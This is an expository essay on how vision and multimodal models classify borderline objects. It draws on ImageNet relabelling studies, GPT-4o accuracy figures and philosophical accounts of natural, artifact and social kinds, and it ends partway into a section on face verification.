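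Categories become more useful when an object's current motion is a poor guide to what it will do next. A child standing at the kerb and a postbox are both stationary, but only the child might step into the road. Categories can also prevent needless braking, since a system that relied on motion alone could treat a plastic bag blowing across the road as an obstacle. If a system can't tell whether an object is a bag or something it must avoid, it can slow down early, which does little harm if the object is a bag.

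Some hazards are not obstacles. In 2026 driverless Waymo taxis passed ramp-closure signs and entered freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Popa (2026), in *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, counts 13 incidents. Miller (2026) reports in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles for a software update and paused its freeway service. Signs and cones are familiar objects, but a car could still enter a closed zone if it failed to detect them, or if it detected them and treated the road as open anyway. Tracking obstacles would not be enough to prevent this because a closed lane can be empty, so the car has to recognise that the lane is closed.

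## Whether naming in free language settles unclear cases

An ImageNet classifier has to label a donut as something else because its list of classes doesn't include "donut". Image-text matching models and multimodal language models can use "donut", "toy gun" or "a mug shaped like a cow", because their developers train them on ordinary phrases as well as single class names. Many disputes over photographs start because the label has to be one name from a list, so longer answers might end some of them. It is less clear that they could settle a borderline case, where people who know everything about the object still can't agree on the word.

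### From a picture to a name

An image-text matching model consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the other turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. Developers train both on captioned pictures, so that the vector for a picture points in nearly the same direction as the vector for its caption. To classify a picture, the model compares its vector v with the vector t(k) for each class name k, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

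m(k) = v · t(k) / (|v| |t(k)|)

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors number by number, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose the image of the unbaked bagel has the vector (0.8, 0.6), "bagel" has (0.96, 0.28) and "dough" has (0.28, 0.96). All three have length 1, so the cosines are 0.94 for "bagel" and 0.80 for "dough", and the model outputs "bagel". If someone adds "an unbaked bagel" to the list, with the vector (0.6, 0.8), that phrase scores highest, at 0.96. Adding it requires no retraining, but someone has to think of the phrase first.

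A multimodal language model also starts with an image encoder. It passes the encoder's output to a language model, which writes an answer one word or word fragment at a time. The answer can be any text, so evaluators have to map it to a class before they can score it. Some search the answer for a class name. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, instead computed a text vector for the answer and chose the class name with the nearest vector.

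Mapping a free-language answer to a fixed label can discard useful detail, such as the "toy" in "toy revolver". An answer such as "a ring of raw bagel dough" has to become "bagel" or "dough", and the software chooses between them by comparing phrases, without using the picture.

### One model, five accuracies

Kisel and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on validation images from 625 ImageNet classes. The table shows its accuracy against the original labels.

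| How GPT-4o had to answer | Pictures | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| In its own words, mapped to the nearest class name | 31,250 | 70.9 |
| With a name from the full list of 1,000 | 31,250 | 75.4 |
| The same, with off-list answers mapped to the nearest name | 31,250 | 76.4 |
| With one of four names, the wrong ones easy to confuse with the label | 625 | 90.7 |
| With one of four names, the wrong ones random | 625 | 99.6 |

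The smaller sample doesn't explain the jump, since GPT-4o scored 74.7% on it with the full list. Several newer models have replaced GPT-4o, so the individual figures are mostly of historical interest, but a spread of almost 29 points for one model is a reason to be cautious about any single accuracy figure.

The 99.6% figure is especially misleading. For 36 of the 625 pictures, the team's annotators had replaced the original label with a different one. The random-choice test offered the original label and three random names, but never the corrected label. GPT-4o almost always picked the original label and was marked correct. When the four names included both labels, it picked the corrected one only about half the time.

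When given the full list of ImageNet classes and told to choose from it, GPT-4o still gave an off-list answer for 5.3% of the pictures. The rate rose to 16.4% for pictures in which the annotators had found no listed class. For Qwen3-VL, the rates were 10.5% and 24.2%. Some of these answers, which researchers often call hallucinations, are better than anything on the list. For one bird, GPT-4o answered "seagull", which is not an ImageNet class, while the annotators had settled for "albatross". About a third of GPT-4o's off-list answers became correct when mapped to the nearest class name.

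Another difficulty is the level of detail. ImageNet has about 120 dog breeds but no class for dogs in general, so the software can't properly score "dog", even though it is a true answer. People usually prefer such everyday names, which psychologists call the basic level, to broader ones like "animal" or narrower ones like a breed. In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) asked two small open models to describe the main subject of 28,250 photographs in as few words as possible. Llama 3.2 Vision used the basic-level name in 60% of its answers and Molmo in 52%. When the prompt told the models to answer as experts, the shares fell to 54% and 49%. Human experts also move towards narrower names, but the expert prompt used up part of a 30-token limit, so some answers may have been cut short.

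Qwen3-VL's image encoder comes from SigLIP2, a model that matches images to text. SigLIP2 scored 83.3% on the pictures in Kisel and colleagues' test, while Qwen3-VL scored 68.7%. Failure to pick up what is in the pictures is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, and part of it probably comes from how Qwen3-VL's answers were worded and mapped to categories.

A later model, GPT-5.4, also trailed the matching models in the tests by Volkov and colleagues. GPT-4o's score of 82.4% against corrected labels is higher than GPT-5.4's 77.6%, but the GPT-4o test left out most wild animals and counted every answer as correct when no listed class fitted.

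The list of classes can also be too fine-grained. ImageNet's classes are WordNet senses, and *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* examined how well people and models agree on which WordNet sense a word has in a text. It measured agreement by kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.600 for pairs of experts and 0.551 for experts paired with leading models. When the researchers merged senses that experts had trouble separating, the models came within the experts' range of disagreement. Some apparent model errors may therefore disappear if a list has fewer overlapping entries.

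### What a longer answer can add

Two people who disagree about whether a toy gun is a gun can usually both accept the description "a toy gun". The description doesn't settle whether the object is a gun, but for many purposes nobody needs to settle that.

*Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (2025) examines this distinction in CLIP. For each category, the researchers subtracted the average vector of real members from the average vector of lookalikes, then averaged the differences across categories:

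u = the average, over all categories c, of [mean vector of lookalikes of c − mean vector of real members of c]

The aim is to find a single "lookalike" direction that applies to both guns and cows, so that a system could report what a thing resembles separately from whether it is real. Calculating that direction requires someone to first sort the pictures into real things and lookalikes, and a deactivated rifle with a plugged barrel would be hard to put in either group.

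Extra words also help when one name has several meanings. "Polecat" can mean a European relative of the ferret or, in some varieties of English, a skunk, and a model can avoid the confusion by adding the Latin name. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes such ambiguity from vagueness and points out that a word can have both. Choosing one meaning still leaves the cases near that meaning's boundary undecided.

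Text in a picture can provide information that the object's appearance does not. An opaque bottle, for instance, is much easier to classify if its label names the contents. Volkov and colleagues tagged 284 single-label pictures in which annotators had to read text to identify the object. The table compares accuracy on these with accuracy on all single-label pictures.

| Model | All single-label pictures (%) | Pictures that require reading (%) | Difference (points) |
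|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.9 | 87.3 | +9.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 76.0 | 91.6 | +15.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| SigLIP2 | 89.1 | 96.5 | +7.4 |
| EVA-02 | 91.5 | 95.4 | +3.9 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.8 | 82.0 | −6.7 |

The gains for the three multimodal language models are too large to be chance, which could easily shift a score by about two points either way. But these models started lower, and SigLIP2 and EVA-02 still beat them on these pictures. Reading printed text helps when a fact is hidden, as the packaging did for the Longshot figure in the Toy Biz case, but no text on an unbaked bagel would settle whether something must be baked to be a bagel.

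Multimodal models are also good at catching mistakes. In the trial that persuaded the ReImageNet team to use them, annotators went back to pictures where they had rejected the original label and GPT-4o had disagreed with their new one. They saw the old label, their own, GPT-4o's and SigLIP2's in random order, without knowing which was which. They replaced their answer with GPT-4o's or added GPT-4o's to it in 52.6% of cases among pictures with one label, and in 49.5% among pictures with several. Kisel and colleagues conclude that even trained annotators' corrections are not fully reliable. The trial doesn't show that the model resolved borderline cases, because an annotator who changes a label after seeing a better suggestion has usually noticed something they missed before, and adding a label can mean that both answers were right.

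A model that answers in words can also output a question about what the label is for. That would help with the toy gun, which counts as a gun for some purposes and not for others. It might help less with bookends, because in Hampton and colleagues' experiment, telling students the purpose barely reduced their disagreement.

Hedging can also mislead by presenting disagreement between people as uncertainty. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compared people's judgements of whether a statement followed from a text with their judgements of whether it followed from a picture. Seeing a picture reduced disagreement about some statements and increased it about others, and people mostly remained confident either way. The models' uncertainty only weakly tracked the people's. When speakers disagree but are confident, as they might be about the unbaked bagel, "people disagree about whether to call this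 a bagel yet" is more accurate than "possibly a bagel".

### A written rule for "book"

Developers can also put a definition in the prompt. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Saying Less* while building a dataset to train multimodal models not to mention objects that aren't in a picture. They wanted a yes or no for each of 160 object names in each of 5,000 photographs. A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, made the first judgements. Some names had unclear boundaries, so the team wrote separate instructions for those names.

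The prompt for "book" defines a book as a "physical book-family reading, writing, or bound document object". A cover, a spine or a set of open pages is enough. E-readers, loose stacks of paper and pictures of books do not count. A menu counts only if it is clearly a booklet or brochure. If the model is unsure, it must answer that the picture shows no book.

Another prompt covers chairs and benches together. Bean bags, car seats and ottomans used as seats count as chairs, but sofas do not. A long seat is a bench even if only one person or toy is sitting on it.

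These rules make the labels more consistent, but many English speakers would not call a brochure a book or an ottoman a chair. The rules are stipulations, and Long and colleagues could reasonably have chosen others. The instruction for unsure cases, which treats borderline objects as absent, is also a stipulation. The rules also introduce new vague phrases, such as "clearly a booklet". Moderation systems that apply written policies rely on stipulated definitions too.

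The team checked each name on 30 random photographs, revising the prompt and drawing a new sample until a sample contained no errors. This is a weak check for uncommon objects. Nearly half of the names apply to fewer than 100 of the 5,000 photographs, or 2%. If a name applies to exactly 2%, a random sample of 30 has about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of including no examples. A sample without errors might therefore not have tested where the name stops applying.

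The definitions then affect how other models use the words. During training, a model loses a point for any part of a sentence that mentions an absent object, such as calling an e-reader a book, and gains a point for any part that mentions only present objects, at least one of them new. After training, the share of mentioned objects that were absent fell from 11.8% to 9.4%, judged by labels made with the same rules. On a separate test, AMBER, the share barely changed, from 4.9% to 4.8%, although the model mentioned more of the objects that were present. Part of the first improvement may come from learning the team's rules rather than recognizing objects better.

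### Degrees of membership in models and people

A model that learned from human language might share people's sense of which members of a category are typical and which are marginal. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with people's ratings of 1,049 items from classic experiments, including McCloskey and Glucksberg's. They grouped the items by the models' internal vectors for the words. The groups matched human categories fairly well, with an average score of about 0.55 (0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match) at each model's best layer.

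The vectors were much worse at showing which items people consider typical, and for most models the correlation with human ratings was below 0.2. Typicality predicted students' yes-or-no answers well in Hampton's analysis, so vectors that miss it would be a poor guide to whether people call bookends furniture. But the study measured vectors for words, not answers to questions, and it left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because their vectors aren't available. Models trained on both pictures and text may do better, since Sawyer and colleagues report that earlier work found stronger typicality effects in them.

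Models do better when they judge similarity from pictures. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had models rate how similar pairs of rocks looked. They put the ratings into a standard psychological model in which people classify a new object by its similarity to remembered examples. The models' ratings predicted people's classifications of the rocks better than people's own similarity ratings did. Good similarity ratings show which rocks lie between two types, but they don't determine where one type should end.

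According to *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025), models agree well with people on the names of typical colours but much less on others. The models also sometimes give the same colour different names on different objects.

Words like "few" and "many" test vagueness directly, because everyone can see and count the objects. *VAQUUM* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2025) contains 20,300 ratings from 203 people, who used a slider to rate how accurately statements such as "There are many apples in the image" described pictures of 2 to 100 objects. Average ratings for "many" rose with the number of objects, without a sharp cutoff.

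The researchers tested five open models, none of them recent. LLaVA-OneVision did best when they measured how likely it was to produce each statement, with a correlation of 0.52 with people's ratings for "many". Its correlation fell to 0.35 in a multiple-choice test, while Molmo's rose from −0.17 to 0.28. When the models had to rate each statement from 0 to 100, most of their answers were near one end of the scale or the other. A model can therefore have graded probabilities for a vague word and still give all-or-nothing answers when asked about it.

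### The same question in different words

If a model had worked out whether an object belongs to a category, rewording the question should not change the answer. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested this with 138 imaginary insurance disputes. In one, a minor accident damages a satellite navigation device inside a car, and the question is whether the device is a car "accessory". The team asked 14 open models and GPT-4 about each dispute in nine ways, for example by swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes", or by asking whether the driver was *not* covered.

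Small changes in a question's format should have predictable effects on a model's answer. If a model gives "yes" a 70% probability when asked whether a driver is covered, it should give "yes" about 30% when asked whether the driver is not covered. But small format changes often led to very different conclusions. The models' answers also correlated at best moderately with those of 1,338 people, though this comparison is slightly unfair to the models because people could answer "can't decide" and the models had to choose.

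*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) is more encouraging. Changing the instructions and rating scale affected models' judgements about whether someone had broken a rule, but those judgements still depended on both the rule's text and its purpose, as people's do. Sensitivity to wording therefore doesn't mean that a model has learned nothing about a concept.

Both studies used text alone, but answers about pictures can be unstable too. In the test by Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, LLaVA-1.5 called far more of the faces seen in objects human when the category descriptions were longer. Kisel and colleagues found that answers also depend on the other pictures in a request. When they sent GPT-4o ten pictures at a time, its accuracy was 75.8% if the classes were mixed and 86.0% if all ten had the same original label, because it tended to repeat one answer for the whole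 group.

People are also inconsistent, but mostly about borderline cases. McCloskey and Glucksberg's students often reversed their answers about items such as bookends, but rarely about clear ones such as chairs. Giving a current multimodal model the same test would show whether it changes its answers about borderline cases or about everything. Consistent answers would not prove that the model had found the boundary, however. A model that always called a toy gun a gun would be consistent, but wrong for a police force counting firearms.

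On this evidence, the models describe borderline cases better than a fixed list can, but they do not resolve them. Purushothama and colleagues discuss *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under a contractor's insurance. Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models for the word's ordinary meaning, reasoning that they had learned from text ranging from novels to comment threads. Even if a future model summarised all that usage perfectly and showed that 60% of English speakers would call the job landscaping and 40% would not, the court would still have to decide whether the insurer should pay.

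## Where the right answer comes from in natural, artifact and social categories

No single source can show which labels are correct in every case, because different facts make different labels correct. A survey could show what English speakers call the installation of a trampoline, but not whether a particular animal is a black-footed ferret. When Kisel and colleagues found that WordNet's definitions did not distinguish ImageNet's cat classes, they asked what the ultimate source of correct labels should be. They mentioned ChatGPT, Wikipedia and GBIF, a database of species records.

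Philosophers commonly divide categories into three sorts. Natural kinds, such as gold and tigers, are groupings that exist in nature. For artifact kinds, such as chairs, people group objects by how they are made and used. Membership in social kinds, such as bridegrooms, depends on social practice.

### Putnam and Kripke on hidden structure

An older theory of meaning held that speakers associate a word with a description, and that the word applies to whatever fits the description. Saul Kripke argued against this in *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave in 1970 that became a book in 1980. Iron pyrites, or fool's gold, is yellow and shiny like gold but isn't gold. Likewise, an animal could look exactly like a tiger without being one.

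Hilary Putnam reached much the same view independently. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes is not H₂O but a different compound, XYZ. The two liquids look and taste the same. In 1750, before modern chemistry, a person on Earth and a double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts about what they each called "water". Putnam argued that their words still applied to different liquids, so nothing in the speakers' heads could have fixed what the words applied to. His own condition for being water is:

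x is water if and only if same(x, s)

Here, s is a normal sample of what speakers on Earth call "water", and same(x, s) means that x and s are both liquids and have the same important physical properties. XYZ fails this test because its structure differs from the sample's. Speakers could use the word for centuries before anyone knew what those properties were.

On this account, all the labellers can agree and still be wrong. Putnam also explained how people can use words for things they can't recognise. He could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still applied only to elms, because he relied on people who knew the difference. He called this the division of linguistic labour, and said that "chair" does not involve it. Mechanical Turk workers are in Putnam's position when they label a ferret, so even a unanimous vote is weak evidence, but they are about as expert as anyone when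 they label a chair.

Philosophers now accept that meaning depends partly on the world outside a speaker's head, according to the philosopher Sarah Sawyer (New Statesman, 2025). This theory, externalism, may cover fewer words than that suggests. In *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, Hampton (2024) argues that words whose reference depends on scientific facts are fairly rare in conversation, and that even names of animals and diseases often have a looser everyday meaning. People seem to use both meanings. They rate a whale higher on being typical of fish than on being a fish, and do the reverse for a seahorse. Hampton explains that they defer to biology about membership but judge typicality by resemblance.

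Putnam recognised that hidden structure also leaves some cases open. The name "jade" covers two minerals with different chemistry, jadeite and nephrite, so samples of jade share no single structure. Putnam also imagined finding animals on Mars that look just like tigers but have a chemistry based on silicon instead of carbon. Whether they are tigers, he wrote, "depends on the context", because the properties that count as important vary with people's interests. This is very close to Waismann's open texture, since a complete chemical description of the animals would not settle whether to call them tigers.

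Richard Boyd's alternative suits living things better. In "Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds" (1991), he described many natural kinds as clusters of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Tigers tend to share stripes, teeth and hunting habits because they inherit them from common ancestors and breed with one another. No one property is essential, so a white tiger or a three-legged one is still a tiger. If an animal has only part of the cluster, there may be no fact about whether it belongs. Boyd accepted this and thought a sharper definition would describe nature less accurately.

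### Twenty experts and a snake

In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) tested how well ImageNet's labels match expert opinion. They recruited 20 specialists, all with at least graduate-level training in the relevant group of animals, to check the 13,450 validation images in ImageNet's 269 wild-animal classes. For each image, a specialist answered yes, no or maybe when asked whether the label was correct. The work cost nearly $10,000, or less than a dollar per image.

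The specialists found that 12.3% of the labels were wrong, compared with the 0.3% that the competition's organisers had found in their check of all kinds of class. The rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles. Five classes were more than 90% wrong. Classes for a single species had more errors (15.5%) than broader ones such as "scorpion" (9.2%), as one would expect if the workers lacked specialist knowledge. The mistakes followed patterns:

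| Class | Wrong labels (%) | What many of the wrong pictures show |
|---|---|---|
| black-footed ferret | 98 | domestic ferrets |
| kit fox | 92 | young foxes of other species |
| goldfinch | 90 | American goldfinches |
| centipede | 60 | millipedes and furry caterpillars |
| leaf beetle | 52 | other beetles sitting on leaves |
| crane (the bird) | 22 | herons and egrets |

The foxes and beetles are good examples of what Putnam and Kripke had in mind. "Kit fox" is the name of one species, and "leaf beetle" is the name of one family. A kit, or young fox, of another species and a ladybird on a leaf both fit what these names seem to describe, but they don't belong to those groups.

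The goldfinches are a different sort of mistake. Americans commonly call the American species a goldfinch, and they know which bird they mean. The label is wrong only because ImageNet also gives the class a Latin name, *Carduelis carduelis*, which belongs to a species found in Europe, Africa and Asia. If ImageNet had used only the English name, most of the 90% would have been correct.

An expert on snakes can identify a snake without knowing what a class on the list is supposed to contain. Luccioni and Rolnick's specialists judged 11.5% of the wildlife classes unclear. One class combines "hognose snake" and "sand viper", which are names for different species, and "kite" covers different birds in different dialects. Another 11.9% of classes overlap with others. For example, the list includes both meerkat and mongoose, though a meerkat is a kind of mongoose. "Tusker" means an elephant with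 long tusks, a category people made up for their own purposes. Most tuskers are African elephants, which have a separate class, and no fact about the elephant makes one of these labels better than the other.

Records can settle what a picture leaves unclear. Volkov and colleagues relabelled a photograph of a snake from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder" after tracing it to Utah. The horned viper lives in the deserts of North Africa, and the sidewinder is a rattlesnake from the deserts of the south-western United States and Mexico. They are not close relatives, but they evolved similar bodies in similar surroundings.

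A snake is a sidewinder because of its ancestry, not where it lives. A horned viper kept in a Utah zoo would still be a horned viper. The photographer's location was useful only because wild horned vipers don't live in America. A snake specialist might not have needed the location, since a visible rattle would have been enough. This probably wasn't an isolated mistake, because Luccioni and Rolnick's specialists rejected 60% of the pictures in the horned viper class.

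Some groups of animals are easier to identify from photographs than others. Luccioni and Rolnick had birds identified down to the species, partly because an image is often enough to determine a bird's species but often not an insect's. Blur or low quality made 10.8% of the fish pictures impossible to identify, but only 0.4% of the bird pictures.

### Hybrids and disputed species

The boundaries between chemical elements exist in nature. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) explains, a chlorine atom has 17 protons and an argon atom has 18, and no atom can have a number in between. Animals of different species, however, can sometimes interbreed, so some animals fall between species.

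ImageNet has separate classes for the coyote, the timber wolf and the red wolf, a rare animal from the south-eastern United States. Bridgett vonHoldt and colleagues compared the genomes of North American wolves and coyotes in 2016 and concluded that the red wolf was a mixture of coyote and grey wolf. In 2019 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the evidence and concluded that it was a valid species. Older DNA could help to resolve the historical part of this dispute. But biologists also have to decide how much interbreeding a species can have in its past and still count as one, and they can't determine that from a genome.

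Red wolves also breed with coyotes today. If a photograph of a pup with one parent of each kind came with its complete family tree, "red wolf" and "coyote" would both still be doubtful labels, and more information about the pup would not make either less doubtful. Whoever maintains the list of classes would have to stipulate an answer or add a class for hybrids.

Cases like this have led some philosophers to doubt that species are natural kinds. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural kinds*, some argue that many or most species don't qualify if every member has to share an essential property. John Dupré thinks there are many equally legitimate ways of sorting organisms, each of which picks out real similarities, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls promiscuous realism. For example, some biological classifications have grouped onions with lilies, though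 cooks and gardeners don't, and neither grouping has to be a mistake.

Scientists sometimes settle such questions by voting. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Hampton describes this as changing both the definition of the word and what it refers to. If so, the label "planet" on a picture of Pluto was correct in 2005 and incorrect in 2007, although Pluto had not changed. The astronomers were responding to discoveries of other bodies much like Pluto, so their choice was not arbitrary, unlike the five-object threshold for a crowd.

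### Whether makers or users decide what an artifact is

Chairs have no common microstructure for a scientist to discover. Putnam thought that his theory applied to artifacts anyway, and imagined finding out that all pencils were living organisms. But he admitted that defining a word by a rough description was more plausible for "pencil" than for "cat".

In "Intention, History, and Artifact Concepts" (1996), the psychologist Paul Bloom proposed that an artifact's history determines its category, as hidden structure does for gold. On his account, an object is a chair if someone successfully made it with the intention that it be the same kind of thing as existing chairs. This explains why a broken clock is still a clock, and why a tree stump doesn't become a chair when a hiker sits on it. Lance Rips had found evidence for a similar view in the 1980s. When he described an object that looked like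 an umbrella but was made as a lampshade, people tended to classify it as a lampshade.

That result could also mean that function decides membership, since chairs vary greatly in appearance but are nearly all for sitting on. Malt and Johnson questioned this in "Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?" (1989) and reported a fuller set of experiments in "Do Artifact Concepts Have Cores?" (1992). They described imaginary objects that had either a category's usual function and a strange form, or its usual form and a strange function. One was a rubber sphere, pulled by a team of dolphins, that carried people across water as a boat does. People often refused to call objects with the usual function members of the category, and often accepted objects that only looked right, so function was neither necessary nor sufficient for membership.

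Bloom replied that an object's appearance is evidence of what its maker intended. Someone who wanted to make a boat would be unlikely to make a rubber sphere, and an object that looks exactly like a boat is very likely to be an attempt at one. This is reasonable, but it makes his theory hard to test, since almost any effect of appearance can count as an effect of inferred intention. A better test is to tell people directly what the maker intended. In *Conditions Under Which Function Information Attenuates Name Extension via Shape*, Truxaw, Krasnow and colleagues (2006) did something close to this with children, who often apply a new name to anything of the same shape. Information about an object's design was neither necessary nor sufficient to stop them. They responded to any information about its function, including how people currently used it.

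When people convert a building, its current use differs from the one it was designed for. Hampton describes a 2009 experiment in which he and others changed the features of an imaginary building step by step from those of a church to those of an art gallery. As the share of people who called it a church fell, the share who called it an art gallery rose, and the two added up to about 100%. By contrast, people were reluctant to put an animal with a mixture of two species' features in either category. People seem to expect an animal, but not a building, to have a true nature that such a mixture violates.

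ImageNet has a class called "church, church building". Suppose that a church has closed and been converted into flats. A photograph of the outside shows the spire and the arched windows, which are good evidence of what the architect intended, but it doesn't show that the building is now housing. An architectural historian would probably accept the label, and a visitor looking for a Sunday service would not. They could both read the deeds and inspect every room without either having to change their mind. For most artifacts, the maker's intention, the form and the use all agree, so an ordinary speaker can choose the right label from a clear photograph.

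### Tomatoes at the port of New York

The purpose of a classification can settle a case that the object's features leave open. In the spring of 1886, John Nix and his fellow importers brought tomatoes from the West Indies to New York. The tariff law of 1883 put a 10% duty on vegetables and let fruit in free. Edward Hedden, who collected duties at the port, taxed the tomatoes as vegetables, and the importers sued to get their money back.

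The Supreme Court of the United States decided the case in *Nix v. Hedden* (1893). The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, describes a trial in which lawyers mostly read dictionaries aloud. The importers' side read the definitions of "fruit", "vegetable" and "tomato", and the collector's side replied with those of "pea", "egg plant", "cucumber", "squash" and "pepper". Two witnesses with 30 years in the trade said the words had no special commercial meaning.

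Justice Horace Gray accepted that a tomato is botanically the fruit of a vine. He ruled for the collector anyway, because the law used "fruit" and "vegetables" in their ordinary sense and concerned tomatoes as provisions (food for sale). He wrote that tomatoes are vegetables in "the common language of the people", since people grow them in kitchen gardens and eat them with the main part of dinner instead of as dessert. The court had taken the same approach to beans, which botanists, but not grocers, classify as seeds.

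Nobody in the case disagreed about what a tomato is, and the ruling didn't contradict the botanists. A set of image labels could accept both "fruit" and "vegetable" for a tomato, but a customs officer has to decide whether to charge the duty.

The method works less well when ordinary usage gives no clear answer. In one study that Hampton reviews, only 10% of people said a mushroom was a vegetable and nobody said it was a fruit, but half agreed that it was "either a fruit or a vegetable". A court could still classify mushrooms by how people serve them, but it would be deciding the matter for the tariff, with little support from what people say.

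### Weddings, money and people who change

A photograph shows a man in a dark suit beside a woman in a white dress. ImageNet has a class for "groom, bridegroom", which WordNet defines as a man taking part in his own marriage ceremony. The man might fit this definition, or he might be an actor, a model for a wedding magazine, or the bride's brother. The label is correct if the wedding is his own, and his clothes are just evidence of that. The couple, the guests and the official at the ceremony would know whether it is. Personal identity is similarly hidden, so face recognition relies on records as well as faces.

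John Searle gave the best-known account of such facts in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), using the formula "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of paper printed by the government's printing bureau (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C) because people collectively accept such paper as money. They don't have to accept each piece separately. Searle pointed out that a dollar bill that fell through a crack in the printing-house floor would still be money, even if nobody ever saw it, but a perfect forgery would not be money even if every shopkeeper took it. Collective acceptance establishes the rule, and each bill's history determines whether it meets the rule. A majority of labellers can therefore be wrong about a banknote, just as they can about a ferret.

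Legal definitions often show the gap between how something looks and what its status is. Hampton recalls serving on a London jury that was told by the judge to convict someone of receiving stolen goods only if it was sure of three things: the accused had the property, someone had stolen it earlier, and the accused knew that. A photograph of a man carrying a television could prove the first condition but neither of the others.

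Sally Haslanger studies social categories that don't depend on anyone agreeing to confer a status. In "Gender and Race" (2000), she defined these categories by social position. She defined a woman as someone whom others systematically subordinate because of bodily features, real or imagined, that they take as signs of a female role in reproduction. She offered this definition as useful for opposing injustice and did not claim that most speakers had it in mind. Critics objected that it excludes any woman whom nobody subordinates. If some categories work like this, the evidence for membership is how a society treats a person over time. A photograph can show features that lead to this treatment, but not the treatment itself.

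People, unlike tigers and banknotes, can also react to how others classify them. Ian Hacking called the resulting categories interactive kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of multiple-personality disorder, where the belief that such people exist helps to bring them into existence. Interactive kinds can still have real members. Hacking traced the category of child abuse to discussions among paediatricians in Denver in 1961, and what it covered changed as lawmakers, police officers and teachers took it up, but the children in those cases were real. People also constructed the category of "satanic ritual abuse", but an inquiry in Britain examined the reports in the 1990s and found no evidence to support any of them.

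When people change in this way, an old label may be accurate for its time but a poor guide to the same category later. More evidence about the original photograph would not fix this. Labels for kinds of people can also insult the people they describe, whether or not the labels are true.

Some social cases stay open even when everyone knows what happened. Hampton mentions that in 2023 the House of Commons was much concerned with whether gatherings during the Covid-19 lockdown had been parties or "work events". Press photographs of people drinking at some of them did not end the argument, because colleagues can drink at a work event. English speakers could also easily disagree about whether a man renewing his vows after 30 years of marriage is a bridegroom that day.

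The table gives two example classes of each kind. It lists "vegetable" with the artifacts because people group vegetables by use, although they don't make vegetables the way they make chairs.

| Example class | Kind | What makes the label correct | Who can find out | A case that stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sidewinder | natural | ancestry shared with other sidewinders | a snake specialist, or a geneticist with a sample | a hybrid with another rattlesnake |
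| red wolf | natural | ancestry, under an agreed definition of a species | geneticists and taxonomists | a pup with a coyote parent |
| church building | artifact | the builder's intention, the form and the use | most speakers, if they know the building's history | a church converted into flats |
| vegetable | artifact (by use) | how people grow, sell and eat it | cooks, grocers and ordinary speakers | a mushroom |
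| bridegroom | social | a marriage ceremony | the couple, the guests or the registrar | a man renewing his vows |
| banknote | social | issue by an authority whose notes people accept as money | the central bank | a withdrawn note that some shops still take |

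## Face identity, where a hidden fact settles the answer

Face verification software compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same person. Border gates use it to check travellers against their passport photographs. The correct answer depends only on whether the same person was in front of the camera both times, so verification doesn't need category definitions, unlike classifying faces by gender or emotion. Neither a woman's ageing from 20 to 60 nor a close resemblance between two strangers changes the correct answer.

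If any category in machine perception always has a right answer, it should be this one.

### How verification works

The software finds the face in each photograph, aligns it to a standard position, and uses a neural network to turn it into a vector. It then compares the two vectors and produces a similarity score, s. The decision rule is:

same person if s(a, b) ≥ T, and different people otherwise

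Here a and b are the photographs and T is a threshold. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) explains that the system's owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy. Patrick Grother works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that runs the main public tests of this software. The ReImageNet team's five-object threshold helped to define what counted as a crowd, but a bank that raises its face threshold doesn't change who its customers are.

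Testers count two kinds of error:

false match rate = different-person pairs scoring T or more / all different-person pairs

false non-match rate = same-person pairs scoring below T / all same-person pairs

If 100 of a million different-person pairs reach the threshold, the false match rate is 0.0001. If 21 of 10,000 same-person pairs fall below it, the false non-match rate, or miss rate, is 0.0021. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the miss rate. To calculate either rate, testers must already know which pairs show the same person, and they learn that from records, not from the faces.

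Grother gives results for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them. One gave a score so low that 48% of different-person pairs would score at least as high. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave scores that fewer than one different-person pair in two million would reach. The software improved, but the correct answer stayed the same because both photographs show Lennon.

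The table shows NIST's recent results as summarised in October 2026 in *FRTE 1:1 Verification* by Neurotechnology, a company that sells face recognition. NIST's list has one algorithm from each of 451 developers, though not all have a result in every test.

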